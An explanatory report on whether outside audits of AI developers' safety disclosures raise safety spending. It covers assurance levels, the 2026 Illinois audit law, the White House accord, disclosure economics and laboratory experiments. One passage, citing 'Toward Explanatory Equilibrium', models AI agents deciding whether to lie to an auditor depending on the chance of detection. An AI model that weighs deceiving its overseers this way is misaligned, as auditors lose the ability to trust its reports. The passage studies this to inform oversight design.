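# Does third-party assurance of AI safety disclosures change what developers do?

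## What assurance of AI safety disclosures is, and how it could change behaviour

Third-party assurance of AI safety disclosures means having an outside body check what an AI developer publishes about safety. It mainly concerns "frontier" developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies publish system cards (documents released with a model that describe its tests and known risks), safety frameworks (standing policies on which risks the company will measure and how it will respond) and risk reports. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require the largest developers to have an outside audit every year, and six companies promised the White House that they would bring in external auditors.

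A *safety disclosure* is a developer's own published statement about the risks of a model or about the company's safety practices. If nobody outside the company has checked it, it is a *self-report*, and readers have good reason to be cautious about it, because the developer knows much more than they do and gains from looking safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or let a reader judge whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of that detail has to stay secret, because a full account of how a model could help build a weapon might help someone build one. Safety teams inside the company can also come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

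So the published account may differ from what the company does. A material difference, meaning one large enough to matter to a reader's decision, is a *divergence*. Divergences can occur without anyone lying. For example, a busy team may skip a review promised in the framework, or the system card may give test results for a version of the model that later training changed.

*Assurance* is a check of a disclosure against evidence, ending in a stated conclusion that other people can rely on. The person or organisation that does the check is the *assessor*, though laws tend to use the word "auditor". Assurance is *third-party* when the assessor is neither the developer nor its customer. The developer may still pay a third-party assessor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows this, but forbids tying the fee to the result and bars an auditor if either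 side has a financial interest in the other. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has some reason to be lenient. Some assessors see only what a customer sees, while an *embedded assessor* works inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems, documents and staff.

### Testing a model, checking a claim, checking a company

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "testing" almost interchangeably for three activities that need to be distinguished here. To test a model, an assessor gives it tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and records how well it does. To check a claim, the assessor inspects logs or reruns a test to verify a statement in a system card, such as that the model scored below a danger threshold in a test the company ran before release. To check practices, the assessor reads release checklists and decision records and interviews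 staff to find out whether the company followed its own procedure when it decided to launch.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. A buyer can learn a good deal about a model from these, but prompting a chatbot will not reveal whether the safety team approved the launch, or whether the company is running a more dangerous model internally without the same safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work that uses deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

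### How much assurance?

Financial auditors use two grades of assurance to tell readers how far to trust a check. For *reasonable assurance*, the higher grade, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, and then states positively that the accounts give a fair picture. The yearly audit of a listed company gives this grade. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less, mostly questioning management and looking for figures that seem out of line, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. The value of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. Reviews of interim accounts carry limited assurance, and so do most of the sustainability reports that companies have assured.

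Brundage and colleagues extend this idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length and access | What the assessor can catch | What the assessor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed training runs; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
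| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, extensive documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentation | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
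| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

They call the cost figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They expected the upper levels in 2027 at the earliest, and only if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

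At AAL-1 the assessor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot catch a gap between documentation and practice, which is what a sceptical reader of a safety framework worries about. An AAL-1 report can therefore be decent evidence about a model but weak evidence about whether its maker does what it promises. The sample conclusions from Brundage and colleagues follow the accountants' wording. At AAL-1 the assessor writes that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", and at AAL-2 that the assessor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Even at AAL-2, the assessor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

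All this is a proposal, and the lists of what each level can catch come from expert judgement. A measured *detection rate* (the share of divergent disclosures that assurance identifies as divergent) would be much better. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the demand for assessments.

### From a finding to a budget

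Suppose the assessor is competent and finds a divergence. Why would a developer devote more money, staff time or computing power to reducing risk (its *safety spending*)? The usual argument runs through a chain of three links:

1. **Detection.** Assurance identifies the divergence.
2. **Response.** Somebody with leverage acts on the result. A buyer picks another model, an insurer raises the premium, an investor pulls back, or a regulator seeks a fine.
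3. **Anticipation.** The developer expects detection and response, and changes its safety spending in advance.

A little arithmetic shows why each link has to hold. Let *s* be the amount a developer saves by skipping safety work that it publicly claims to do. Let *p* be the chance that assurance exposes the gap, *q* the chance that buyers or others then act, and *L* the loss they inflict. A developer that cares only about money will do the work if

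*p* × *q* × *L* > *s*.

In an invented example, skipping the work saves $10 million, the possible loss is $50 million, and *p* and *q* are both 0.5. The expected loss is $12.5 million, so doing the work pays. If *q* falls to 0.2 because few buyers read assurance reports, the expected loss drops to $5 million and skipping the work pays, even though the assessor is as good as before. If *p* or *q* is zero, the expected loss is zero however large *L* is. The decision depends on the developer's own estimates of these values, so even an excellent assessor will not change next year's budget if managers think nobody will look or nobody will care.

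Response looks like the least reliable link where it depends on fines. The Illinois General Assembly capped the civil penalty for companies with annual revenue above $500 million at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue and roughly the price of one AAL-2 audit. Buyers, insurers and investors would have to apply most of the pressure.

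Brundage and colleagues expect audits to change what developers do. They argue that audits would give buyers a common reference point, give insurers the data they need to write policies, and help audited developers win government contracts. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. Their prediction about how markets would behave is plausible, but it needs testing.

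Assurance can also affect safety without passing through the chain. An assessor may find a flaw and the developer may fix it without any buyer knowing. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found problems that developers then addressed. This is a real benefit, but it is weak evidence about incentives, since a developer may gladly fix what an assessor finds and still spend no more on preparing for the next assessment.

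A developer could also respond to assurance by promising less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that audits under the Illinois law confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A vague standard is easier to comply with than a demanding one. Divergence could therefore fall while safety spending stays flat, so a study of assurance has to measure the two separately.

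### The experiment that would answer the question

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher could require a randomly chosen half of a large group of AI developers to publish self-reports, and have a third party assure the disclosures of the other half. Within each half, a second random draw would decide which developers could earn a *reward*, meaning a benefit for safety spending or for an assured disclosure, such as a subsidy, a lower insurance premium, legal protection or preference in contracts. The invented figures below give average safety spending in each of the four resulting groups, as a share of the research budget.

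| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 4% | 5% |
| Assured disclosure | 6% | 9% |

In this made-up result, assurance alone adds two percentage points and the reward alone adds one. Together they add five, which is two more than the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one would find the five-point difference but couldn't tell how much of it came from assurance, the reward, or the combination of the two.

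In the self-report cell with a reward, companies may do more safety work or merely claim to have done more, since nobody verifies their reports.

Random assignment matters because developers that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful to begin with, so comparing them with other developers would make the audit look more effective than it is.

Besides spending, the researcher would record what buyers choose. A survey would be cheap, but it would measure only *stated preference*, what buyers say they would choose. A developer's revenue depends on *revealed preference*, what buyers choose when their own money or outcome is at stake. The researcher would also count false statements, using a *back-check*, a second, independent measurement, in all four cells. In the assured cells, the back-check tests whether the assessor reported truthfully. In the self-report cells, which have no assessor,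 it is the only way to find false statements. If 20 disclosures from assured developers diverged from the back-checks and the assessors had flagged 12 of them, the detection rate would be 60%.

This experiment could hardly be run on frontier developers because there are too few of them. Dividing the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 among the four cells would put only one or two in each. The companies also compete for the same customers, so an assured rival could make a self-reporting company look worse than it otherwise would. Real studies have to depart from this design by using participants who play the part of developers, studying another industry, or following companies that chose assurance for themselves. Comparing each study with the four cells and the measures of spending, buyer choice and false statements shows where it falls short of the design.

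### Laws and promises in late 2026

Illinois has gone furthest, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly starts the annual audits on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks also starts on January 1, 2028. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The audit covers a section of the law that also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it should reach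 the honesty of disclosures as well as conduct. The audit provisions do not specify a level of assurance. California has so far regulated the auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a statute that gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and that expressly requires no developer to hire one. A companion law, which CalMatters 

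tracks as *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered ones from that date. Virginia's HB 797 took effect on July 1, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), but the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) show that it orders only a study of whether a framework for similar organisations is feasible.

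Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The external auditor checks the company's practices by assessing whether controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The findings go to the board, and none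 of the four layers obliges the company to publish them, so buyers and insurers may have nothing to act on. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act that began on August 2, 2025. Its signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their highest-risk models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. Evaluators can do this without comparing the company's published account with what its staff did.

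## What economic models predict

The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and the White House accord is barely two months old, so neither has had time to change a safety budget. Since 1970, economists have studied markets in which sellers know more than buyers. Their models show which conditions must hold for assurance to raise a developer's safety budget, though they cannot forecast the size of that budget.

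### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars, uses second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. In the main example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from any sale. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they all sell at one price.

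Suppose the price is 1. Owners offer only the cars they value at 1 or less, which have an average quality of 0.5. A buyer values the average car on offer at 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.6, the better cars leave the market, average quality falls to 0.3, and a buyer values the average car at 0.45. At every price, buyers value the average car on offer at less than the price, so nobody sells a car. Akerlof counted the lost sales as a cost of dishonesty, because people who pass off bad goods as good ones cheat their customers and also drive honest sellers out of business.

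AI developers are in a similar position if buyers cannot compare how safe their models are. A developer that spends more on safety bears the full cost, but the whole industry shares the resulting gain in buyers' trust. The lemons argument therefore predicts that developers will spend too little on safety, but not that the market will disappear. AI models still sell because buyers can see price, speed and much of what a model can do. Developers can also choose how much to spend on safety, whereas the owners in Akerlof's model cannot change the quality of their cars.

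### Unravelling

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more hopeful result, now called *unravelling*. It assumes that a seller may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check any claim for free. Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers pay more for a higher expected score. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent developer has 1, 2 or 3, and assume 2, so the developer with 3 publishes as well. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the developer with 2 also publishes. Only the developer with 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score.

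If unravelling worked for AI safety, nearly every developer would seek assurance voluntarily, and Illinois would not have needed a law. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, treats the failure of unravelling as one of its main questions. Most of the assumptions behind unravelling look doubtful for AI safety.

Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the delay it causes may cost a developer far more. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that careful development is especially expensive when the first company to release a product gains a lasting lead. They concede that AI may not offer such a lead, in which case developers would face less pressure to cut corners.

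Silence is also hard to interpret. A developer that publishes nothing about a risk may have found a problem, or may never have run the test. As long as buyers can't tell which, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result. People may be too trusting of silence even when they know that the other side has the information. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of AI get little feedback about rare, severe risks.

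Customers also care about different parts of safety. A bank may worry about leaked data and a school about harmful content. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, a firm, good or bad, may keep quiet even if disclosure costs nothing. A developer can also choose which part of safety to talk about. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman with a chart showing the low lifetime cost of one furnace. A wary customer would ask what the other charts look like, and the reader of a system card likewise has reason to ask about the tests the developer did not choose.

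Buyers must also understand what they read. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model two AI companies that can each sell a fast, cheap model or a slower, more reliable one. Certificates are always truthful, but only some users understand them. Suppose each user gains 10 from the extra reliability and loses 2 from the slowness, so the reliable model is better by 8. If 30% of users understand the certificate, the average user sees an advantage of only 1 (30% of 10, minus 2). If 10% understand it, the average user sees a disadvantage of 1. For some costs, this produces what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap, in which both companies sell the unreliable model although society would be better off if one switched. Standardised certificates help by increasing the share of users who understand them. Legal liability for errors works even if a company's customers never read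 certificates, because it makes the unreliable model more expensive to sell.

Finally, the people at risk may not be customers. Askell and colleagues compare this with a recall of Volkswagen cars whose faulty brakes endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. A buyer who reads every assurance report will still pay only for safety that benefits them. Buyers receive only a small fraction of the total benefit of reducing catastrophic risks, so developers would spend too little on safety even if buyers had perfect information.

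### When does honest spending pay?

A small model shows how detection and rewards work together. A developer has three options: do the safety work and say so, skip the work and claim to have done it, or make no claim. Let *c* be the cost of the work, including any delay. A claim that buyers believe earns a price premium *p* and a reward *r*. The assessor catches a false claim with probability *d*, and the developer then gets neither the premium nor the reward and pays a penalty *F*. Honest claims always pass. The three options pay:

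- **Spending:** *p* + *r* − *c*
- **Lying:** (1 − *d*)(*p* + *r*) − *dF*
- **Silence:** 0

Spending is at least as good as lying when

*d*(*p* + *r* + *F*) ≥ *c*,

and at least as good as silence when *p* + *r* ≥ *c*. The left side of the first condition is what a liar puts at risk (the premium, the reward and the penalty) multiplied by the chance of losing it. A developer that cares only about money does the work if both conditions hold.

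If *c* = 10, *p* = 8 and *F* = 2, in millions of dollars, spending loses $2 million without a reward and gains $8 million with a reward of $10 million.

| Chance of detection | Lying pays, no reward | Best choice, no reward | Lying pays, reward of 10 | Best choice, reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Lie | 18 | Lie |
| 0.5 | 3 | Lie | 8 | Spend or lie (equal) |
| 0.8 | 0 | Lie or stay silent (equal) | 2 | Spend |
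| 1 | −2 | Stay silent | −2 | Spend |

Without the reward, no company spends on safety, even if the assessor catches every lie, because the premium of 8 doesn't cover the cost of 10. Better detection makes companies that would have lied stay silent instead, so disclosures become more honest but models don't become safer. The reward makes spending worthwhile only if someone checks the claims. With no detection, it raises the payoff from lying from 8 to 18, so companies make false claims to collect it.

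Rewards and detection therefore reinforce each other. With a reward of 10, the assessor has to catch half of all false claims to make honesty more profitable than lying. With a reward of 20, catching a third is enough, because a liar has more to lose. This holds only if a developer that is caught loses the reward. If a government pays a subsidy up front and never recovers it, *r* drops out of the first condition. At a detection rate of 0.8, lying then earns 10, while spending earns 8.

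If the assessor also wrongly fails a share *e* of honest claims, the first condition becomes (*d* − *e*)(*p* + *r* + *F*) ≥ *c*. With a reward of 10, an *e* of 0.1 raises the required detection rate from 0.5 to 0.6.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a closely related condition for AI agents that report to an auditor. An agent gains *V* if the auditor misses a false report and loses *L* if the auditor catches it, while an honest report earns nothing. If both reports take the same effort to write, the agent no longer gains from lying once the chance of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*). This is the choice between lying and silence in the example above. With 18 to gain and 2 to lose, the auditor has to catch 90% of lies, but if the penalty rises to 18, catching half is enough. Large penalties can therefore make up for weak detection, but only if the law allows them.

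### Models built for AI

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Accidents cost these firms money, and both they and the provider can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training, with diminishing returns. The provider bears no accident costs, but it can charge more for a safer model. It may still invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it bargains over the fee with each firm and captures only part of the benefit.

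Tsoy compares audits, fines and subsidies as ways to raise safety investment. An audit that enforces a minimum level of safety never lowers total investment, but a strict minimum cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents also raise investment and lower profits. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but somebody has to fund them.

In the equations, an audit can increase a developer's safety spending without making its customers' chatbots safer, which matters for measuring the audit's effect. Each customer firm has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall in what the developer supplies. Suppose the target is 100 and the developer supplies 60, so the firm adds 40. If an audit pushes the developer up to 80, the firm adds only 20 and the total is still 100. The total rises only once the developer supplies more than 100.

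Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which amounts to setting *d* to 1, so the paper can show what follows if audits work but not whether they work. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main focus of the Illinois law.

Other researchers treat enforcement as a costly choice and model it with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is earning more instead of calculating the best move. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators, who could be private auditors, decide whether to enforce the rules. In the basic version, regulators get their funding whenever users adopt, however well they do their job. Enforcement costs them money and earns them nothing, so they stop enforcing. Developers then stop complying, however large the fine,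 because nobody imposes it. Users adopt only if even an unsafe system is better than none.

Alalawi and colleagues then add a payment to regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. In one set of simulations, the payment exceeds the cost of punishing a developer by 1.5, and enforcement costs 0.5. Once all users have adopted AI, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. When enforcement deters enough developers to bring the unsafe share below a third, regulators stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. Under some starting conditions, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

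Users can break the cycle by refusing to adopt AI systems when the regulator has a bad reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding, which is worth 4 in these simulations. That loss is large enough to justify enforcement when it costs 0.5, which can lead to full adoption of safe systems, but not when it costs 5. This is discouraging for frontier AI, where good assessments need scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

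Users in that model learn a regulator's reputation for free. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead makes users pay to check on developers over repeated rounds, and defines trust as checking less often. The model has no assessors, but a good assurance report could make checks cheaper. In one simulation of ten rounds, a developer earns 4 each time its system is used, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. If users always adopt without checking, an unsafe developer averages 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. If users check and leave after the first bad experience, the unsafe developer earns money in only one of the ten rounds and averages 0.39.

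Users who check on developers can keep them in line even when the penalty is weak. But once developers behave well, users see little reason to pay for checks and go back to trusting blindly. When checks are cheap, developers in the simulation settle on safety. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rises and falls in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers neglect safety and adoption collapses. Penalties larger than the cost of safety make safe behaviour much less fragile, and Bashir and colleagues recommend combining them with cheap monitoring.

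### What makes an assessor look hard?

In these models somebody has to want to find the problem. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, ask how a government should pay private auditors when it can't tell the careful ones from the careless ones. A careful auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies and a careless one catches none, but being careful costs 1 more. The AI companies can see which kind of auditor they face, and many learn to be safe only when the auditor is careful. With a payment of 1.2 per company, auditors facing such companies earn:

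| How the government pays | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Fee, withdrawn if the auditor misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a careful auditor deters companies from being unsafe and then has nobody to catch. Only the third scheme, which Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives", makes careful auditing more profitable than careless auditing. Even this scheme doesn't always get the market started. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, even a careful auditor misses so many cases that it loses most of its fees, and a careless one earns more.

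The scheme depends on the government finding out what the auditor missed, which requires back-checks like those in a trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The model also assumes that companies can judge an auditor's quality but the government can't, which is odd, though companies do see the auditor at work. The main simulations have 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The journal version of the paper, Bova (2024), adds that cutting the number of auditors to about 10 changes nothing, but cutting the number of AI companies to about 10 weakens the scheme's benefit, and there are fewer frontier AI companies than that.

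An assessor paid by developers may have a different reason to withhold information. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a certifier with no competitors can profit by revealing very little. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, buyers pay for expected quality, and the certifier announces only that a seller is "certified". If every seller gets the certificate, buyers learn nothing from it and pay the average, 5. But they assume a seller without one has quality 0, and would pay that seller nothing. Every seller will therefore pay almost 5 to be certified. If the certifier published exact scores instead, the weaker sellers would stay away, and the certifier could earn at most 1.25 per seller, averaged over all sellers.

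In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure, and the result doesn't depend on developers wanting flattering reports. This is a reason to be wary of assurance that reports only a pass. The Illinois law offers some protection because it also requires auditors to describe material deviations.

### Predictions that evidence could overturn

The clearest prediction is that a reward increases spending only when someone checks the companies' claims. Real developers have different costs, so suppose that *c* is spread evenly from 0 to 20 across companies, with the same premium and penalty as before and a detection rate of 0.8. Without assurance, no company spends, whether or not there is a reward. With assurance, adding a reward of 10 raises the share of companies that spend from 40% to 80%. An experiment that varies both assurance and the reward could test this prediction,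 using either people or, as in some recent simulations, language models as players.

The models also predict that stricter checking without a reward will make some companies claim less instead of doing more. Researchers can test this by comparing disclosures and safety spending before and after an audit law takes effect. They can also test Bova and colleagues' prediction that paying auditors for vigilance will produce more reports of violations than a flat fee does, at least until companies adjust.

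Economic models need inputs that can't be derived from assumptions about rational companies, such as the premium that buyers will pay for an assured AI model, the share of false claims that an embedded assessor will catch, and how far managers care about anything besides profit. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-driven to explore a kind of worst case, but say that they don't find the assumption plausible. A developer whose staff would refuse to launch an unsafe model may do the safety work even where lying would be more profitable, and an audit might change very little about what that developer does.

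## Experiments on developers' safety choices

No published paper or registered trial found by December 2026 had run the four-cell experiment on assurance and rewards, even with volunteers playing developers. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) varied what people learned about AI systems, but its participants were users. The closest experiments each include part of the design. In one, developers race each other without any customers, and in several others, sellers describe their products to buyers under different rules about honesty.

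### Racing with no customers to convince

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies, and 340 finished. Each played a company in a technology race against one rival, for £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and also paid more in that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

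The winner risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

| Maximum setback risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on | Players from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
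| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. That group chose Unsafe more often, but it had a very different mix of nationalities. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and paired players' influence on each other, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

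The rules reward a small amount of unsafe play, which may explain why a 90% risk put off so few people. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once wins outright, faces a setback risk of only 10% (one ninth of 90%), and can expect about 99 points.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the level of risk did. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind in one version of the analysis, and about a quarter higher in another, where the difference could have been due to chance. Among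 players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these results as exploratory and warn against reading them as the causal effect of one round on the next.

This is a useful baseline because the players published nothing and had no buyers to impress. They saw each other's choices after every round, so rivals had perfect information about each other, yet Unsafe was still the more common choice at every level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency and monitoring, which their experiment didn't vary. If developers react to rivals as these players seem to have done, proof that a competitor does its safety work might ease the race, but proof that it doesn't might give other developers an excuse to neglect theirs.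 Every player had a rival, so the results don't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### Checked and unchecked claims

The closest thing to a test of assurance itself comes from research on corporate social responsibility. *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility* (Etilé and Teyssier, 2016) compared certified labels with uncertified claims. According to Etilé and Teyssier's 2012 working paper, eight sellers and twelve buyers traded an imaginary good over 20 periods, using points worth one euro for every 8. Each unit cost a seller at least 20 points to produce, and a seller who chose a higher cost gave the difference to a real charity. The donation resembles spending to reduce catastrophic risk fairly well, because it costs the seller money, buyers can't see it, and the benefit goes to outsiders.

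| Version of the market | What sellers could tell buyers |
|---|---|
| No label | Only the price |
| Certified label | Sellers could use the label only if they donated at least 5 points per unit |
| Unchecked claim | Any seller could use the label, but a false one had a one-in-three chance of carrying a public warning |
| Brand | The same as the unchecked claim, with sellers' reputations added |

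Only certification raised donations. In the market with unchecked claims, all the products ended up with a label, so the label carried no information. Buyers paid more anyway, and sellers made higher profits while donating no more than before. Etilé and Teyssier call this a halo effect. Self-reports could similarly bring AI developers money without any extra safety work.

The payoffs help explain why a one-in-three chance of exposure didn't keep sellers honest. Lying saved a seller 5 points per unit. If an exposed offer sells nothing, and honest and false labels otherwise sell equally well, a liar loses a third of their margin on average. Lying is then more profitable unless that margin is at least 15 points, which requires a price of 35 or more for a good that costs the liar 20 to make. Competition between eight sellers makes such a price hard to sustain.

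The certified label was free and never wrong, which no AI assessor can promise. The experiment compares only a perfect check with a weak one, so it can't show how accurate an assessor has to be. It also lacks a reward beyond what buyers pay. A researcher could easily add one by paying sellers 5 points for every labelled unit they sell in both the certified and the unchecked market. In the certified market, the payment would cover the whole cost of earning the label honestly. In the unchecked market, it would also go to sellers who lied and escaped a warning. Together with the existing versions, this would come close to the four-cell design.

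An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Environmental Labeling and Incomplete Consumer Information in Laboratory Markets*, Cason and Gangadharan (1999) had sellers offer goods of differing environmental quality to buyers who couldn't tell them apart before purchase. Reputations and unverified claims sometimes increased the number of clean goods, but only an outside body that charged a fee to verify claims did so reliably. The fee makes the experiment a little more realistic than one with free labels.

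### Why precise disclosure works better

Even a true statement may not reach its intended audience. In *Revealing good deeds*, Harrs, Rockenbach and Wenner (2022) set up markets of four sellers and two buyers who traded for 30 periods. Each seller chose a price and a donation to UNICEF of 0 to 100 points per sale. Donating 50 points cost the seller 18, and donating 100 cost 29. A buyer gained 100 points from the product, whatever the donation.

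Buyers never saw the donations in one version and always saw them in another. In the other three, sellers decided whether to reveal the figure, which then appeared with a probability of 100%, 85% or 60%, depending on the version. Harrs and colleagues meant the lower probabilities to represent labels that buyers overlook or don't understand.

When disclosure was voluntary and always got through, donations came close to the level under full transparency. When disclosure sometimes failed to get through, donations were significantly lower than under full transparency, and sellers made higher profits by spending less and charging larger mark-ups.

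Both generous and ungenerous sellers have less reason to donate when some messages are lost, because a buyer who sees a blank can't tell whether the seller stayed silent or the message didn't get through. Suppose that, out of 100 sellers, 50 donate 50 points and choose to reveal it, while the other 50 donate nothing and stay silent. If every message gets through, a blank means a donation of zero. If only 60% get through, 20 generous sellers also show up as blanks, and the average donation behind a blank is about 14 points. Sellers who gave nothing then get credit for donations they didn't make, while generous sellers get recognition for only some of theirs.

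This result fits the unravelling argument more closely than the result of the laboratory game, in which receivers were too trusting of silence. Buyers in these markets behaved as if they understood fairly well what a missing figure meant. Harrs and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because their sellers chose how much to donate, whereas many disclosure experiments assign quality at random.

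Sellers in this experiment could not lie, because any figure that reached a buyer was true. Every disclosure was in effect already assured, so Harrs and colleagues tested how clearly assured information must be communicated, and did not test whether assurance works better than a self-report. The lesson for AI is that disclosures must be clear as well as accurate. If an assessor's report is heavily redacted, or uses terms that differ from one company to the next, a buyer may be unable to distinguish a developer with a poor result from one whose good result was obscured. How much precision is enough remains unclear, because the results for the 100%, 85% and 60% versions did not clearly differ.

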